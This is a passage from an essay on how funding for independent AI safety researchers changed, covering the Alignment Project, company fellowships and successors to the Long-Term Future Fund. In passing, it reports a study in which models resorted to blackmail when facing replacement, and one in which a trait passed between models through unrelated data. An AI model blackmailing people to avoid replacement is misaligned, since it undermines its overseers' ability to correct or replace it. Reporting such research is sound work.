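These are the good results a supporter of bridge grants would hope for. They are less useful for comparing fellowships with stipends, because neither programme followed similar people who had received only money. Both programmes also selected participants from their applicants, and Astra's first cohort may have been stronger or luckier than later ones.

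The figures also leave out people who wanted to remain independent. Astra looks for applicants who want a full-time safety job or plan to start an organization, and it offers help with both. A fellow who went on to work alone would not have met the program's goals, even if their research was good.

### The Alignment Project and the need for a host

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defines an eligible applicant as someone affiliated with a university, research body, nonprofit or suitable company. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with that organization for the whole of the grant, so doctoral students normally can't lead a project, although they can work on one.

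At a webinar that August, the organizers were more welcoming. They said that independent researchers with a good idea could apply and that they didn't prefer a large team to one person. They also said they would usually pair an independent applicant with an organization to receive and manage the money. Both sets of answers are in the same document, and it isn't clear whether the organization would also have to employ the researcher.

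Independent researchers could join somebody else's project more easily. Collaborators could be individual consultants from outside the host institution. The host received the whole grant, paid the collaborators and took responsibility if something went wrong. Funders therefore didn't have to make a separate agreement with each person, but an independent researcher first had to persuade an institution to take them on.

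A host also helped with cash flow. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on the project's milestones. On a one-year, £120,000 project, the recipient might have to cover £10,000 of costs before the first payment arrived. A university can do that from its own funds, while someone who has just left a job would need savings. The funders would consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases.

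The Alignment Project's terms also disadvantaged newcomers. Applicants had to show that they had already delivered work in the field, and grants could not pay for training. The smallest grant was £50,000 (about $67,000), well above the LTFF's average. The project was therefore a possible replacement for the LTFF's larger grants to proven researchers, but not for its upskilling grants.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the total. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had by then brought the fund to £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 (about $600,000) per project, almost exactly the average in Open Philanthropy's 2022 competition for alignment projects.

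The announcement doesn't give the number of awards to individuals. If the organizers applied their employment rule strictly, there were none in the LTFF's sense, because every lead applicant had an employer. The three projects it describes all belong to well-established people:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
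- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep advanced AI under control, including what a system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

These projects are quite varied, and the last two are in fields that the LTFF rarely supported. Funders can evidently still back unusual research through host institutions, although these institutions limit who can lead it.

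The UK AI Security Institute said it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but changed its plans. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute expects to run more academic grant programmes, which may be even less useful to people outside universities.

### Two meanings of "independent"

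On February 19, 2026, OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total fund, and described the money as support for independent research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses "independent" to mean outside the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford are independent in that sense. When Adam Gleave worried in 2020 about people working independently, he meant people without an organization around them, and he would have given a professor as an example of the alternative.

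| | Works apart from AI companies | Works with an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| **Has no employer** | LTFF grantee working alone | Anthropic fellow |
| **Has an employer** | Stanford professor on an Alignment Project grant | Anthropic researcher |

OpenAI used "independent" even more loosely when it announced its fellowship two months later. It said the programme would support independent safety research, but the fellows would work closely with OpenAI mentors. They were independent mainly in the sense that they weren't OpenAI employees.

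The LTFF had begun to use both meanings of "independent" by 2024, when it argued for paying experts who were free to disagree with AI companies. But most of its grants to researchers went to people with no institution, so it rarely had to say which kind of independence it was funding.

OpenAI argued for supporting research outside the laboratories. It thought companies were best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but had no special advantage in many other kinds of research. Outsiders could test different assumptions and explore theoretical ideas that didn't fit any one organization's plans. If today's methods stop working as AI improves, the field will need people who have been working on other approaches.

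Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had made a similar case for paying newcomers to think from scratch. But OpenAI argued for a variety of ideas and said little about how researchers should earn a living. Someone could accept its whole argument and still believe that nearly every researcher should have an employer. Adding the £27 million to earlier grants for individuals would therefore greatly exaggerate how much money was available to people working alone.

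### The end of the LTFF and what replaced it

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they were closing the fund because they had decided to step back and believed that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended. Nothing in this explanation suggests that they had lost faith in independent researchers.

The LTFF had been running on very little staff time. According to rough notes by Austin and others, it had about five part-time managers, most of them volunteering around ten hours a month, and was looking for a new chair. The notes also report that Open Philanthropy stopped funding the LTFF from 2024, and that the fund still supported a lot of independent safety research. The writers labelled the notes as almost entirely unchecked, so the details may be wrong, but the account of thin staffing fits the managers' own complaints about being overwhelmed.

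The Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to give 75% of its remaining money to its usual kinds of project and 25% to a successor. The fund said it wouldn't need to lower its bar significantly to spend the money. Some independent researchers could therefore still win a last grant on roughly the old terms, but they could no longer expect the fund to renew it. This mattered most to people like Robert Miles, who had built a career partly on repeated grants.

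The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin with a full-time team. It covers technical safety, governance, and supporting work such as forecasting. EA Funds wants it to fund projects early and fast, and to tolerate failure. This approach sounds much like the LTFF's in 2019. Full-time staff should also be able to answer applicants sooner.

EA Funds has different reasons, however. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organizations, so the new fund aims to help create more. A researcher who might found an organization fits this aim better than one who wants to work alone on a hard problem, even if the fund accepts applications from both.

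Some former LTFF managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and another project, Lightcone Commons. This may preserve some of their experience of judging individuals, but it also divides the work among people who had already struggled to keep up with it together.

Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund can't easily fill the gap by themselves. Both can support very unusual work if the right donor or evaluator likes it. But neither gives an unknown applicant an open form and a manager whose job is to read it, as the LTFF did for most of its existence.

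### What a host adds

Two of the reasons for hosted support are mentorship and computing. OpenAI wrote that research needing frontier models and a lot of computing is often difficult for independent researchers. Its fellowship only partly solves this, because fellows get credits and a mentor but no access to internal systems. Anthropic's and Constellation's computing budgets solve more of the problem. A fellow with $15,000 a month can repeat an experiment on several models, while someone with only a stipend might have to draw conclusions from one.

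Hosts also monitor the work more closely. The LTFF could find out after a year that a project had failed in its second month, whereas an Astra fellow meets two people every week. On the Alignment Project, the research sponsor typically holds monthly calls, and the recipient must report progress before being paid. This is mostly a burden for researchers who work well alone, but a weekly meeting could save most of the grant when someone is stuck and reluctant to admit it.

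A programme can also assess strangers more easily than a small fund can. Constellation puts applicants for experimental work through a coding test, work tests and an interview, and can use the same exercises for everybody, whereas Habryka didn't have time to check each stranger in 2019. A well-designed test can show whether a stranger can do the work, though not who has the best ideas.

Personal connections still matter, though. Constellation asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include someone from its network. OpenAI also requires references. Readers had complained about the same advantage for insiders in the LTFF's April 2019 round, when the fund had no tests to offset it.

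### Whose questions do fellows study?

Mentors can narrow research even when fellows are free to choose. Anthropic's fellows choose from ideas its researchers propose, and their work has to fit the company's research priorities. Astra's host organizations also propose projects to fellows in the experimental stream. Zhu's three "deconfusion" researchers from 2019 would have had trouble with either arrangement, since they came with their own questions and had no experiments to run.

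Fellowships now cover a broader range of research areas. Anthropic has added mentors in computer security and in model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Its fellows have studied how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In their example, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model.

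The programme now also includes tracks that are not labelled as safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems for the January 2027 cohort. Both skills can help make AI safer, but companies also need them to make AI more capable. Habryka had the same worry about academic training in 2019, and a fellowship inside an AI company is closer to that capabilities work than a university is.

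The LTFF's worry about critics also applies here. A third or more of fellows join Anthropic, and a fellow who hopes to do so has a reason not to annoy it. The best evidence against this worry is a project in which fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. Models across the companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic advertises the study to new applicants. It is plainly willing to publish bad news about how models behave, but this doesn't show that a fellow could comfortably argue that the company should stop building them.

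Outsiders were more suspicious of OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* pointed out that OpenAI publicized its programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing looks bad, though OpenAI probably began planning the programme before the article appeared, since it already had mentors, offices and dates. *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (Waters, 2026) objected that fellows usually have no authority over product releases and that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would use their findings.

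The same is true of anyone on an LTFF stipend, who has even less chance of being heard inside a company. A fellow's work can affect products. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) after seeing only a handful of examples. According to Anthropic, this became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Working with a company probably gives researchers more influence over its safety measures but less freedom to oppose its plans.

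The Alignment Project reduces this dependence by combining many funders. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but a government institute convenes the panel that considers proposals, including any that one of these companies dislikes. OpenAI stated that its donation would not influence selection and would pay for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted.

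### People who fit no programme

Fellowships are easiest for people who can move to an expensive city for a few months and work full-time on the programme's schedule. The people with families or established careers whom Marius Hobbhahn had in mind may find five months in Berkeley, with no promise of work afterwards, even harder to accept than a grant. Some programmes are flexible about location. OpenAI lets fellows work remotely, Anthropic has an office in London, and Constellation offers British fellows a place to work there and allows remote work in rare cases.

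Timing is another difficulty. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes for people outside the usual routes into the field and warns that many open for applications only briefly, once or twice a year. By October 2026, many winter cohorts had already closed to applicants. Anyone who lost a job that month might have had to wait until spring, whereas the LTFF had accepted applications year-round from 2021. But its decisions were often slow, so the wait for money wasn't always shorter.

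Experienced people have also gained some options. Larkin's map includes the Anthropic Residency, a paid six-week to six-month research placement for established technical leaders. This partly addresses the complaint that fellowships are only for beginners, but it is another temporary position at a company.

Researchers who wanted to spend a year or more on their own question had the fewest choices. The main MATS programme still lasted ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 for computing, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The Alignment Project could fund up to two years, but only for people who had a track record and a host institution. Coefficient Giving's career programme still accepted individuals if they could explain which career the grant would lead to.

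Some new support came without a mentor or a cohort. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for training models, to people doing safety research on models that anyone can download. The company invited anyone whose safety project could use the credits to get in touch, and deliberately left its list of suggested topics open. The credits didn't cover living expenses, but for a researcher with savings or a part-time job, they could pay for experiments that once required a laboratory.
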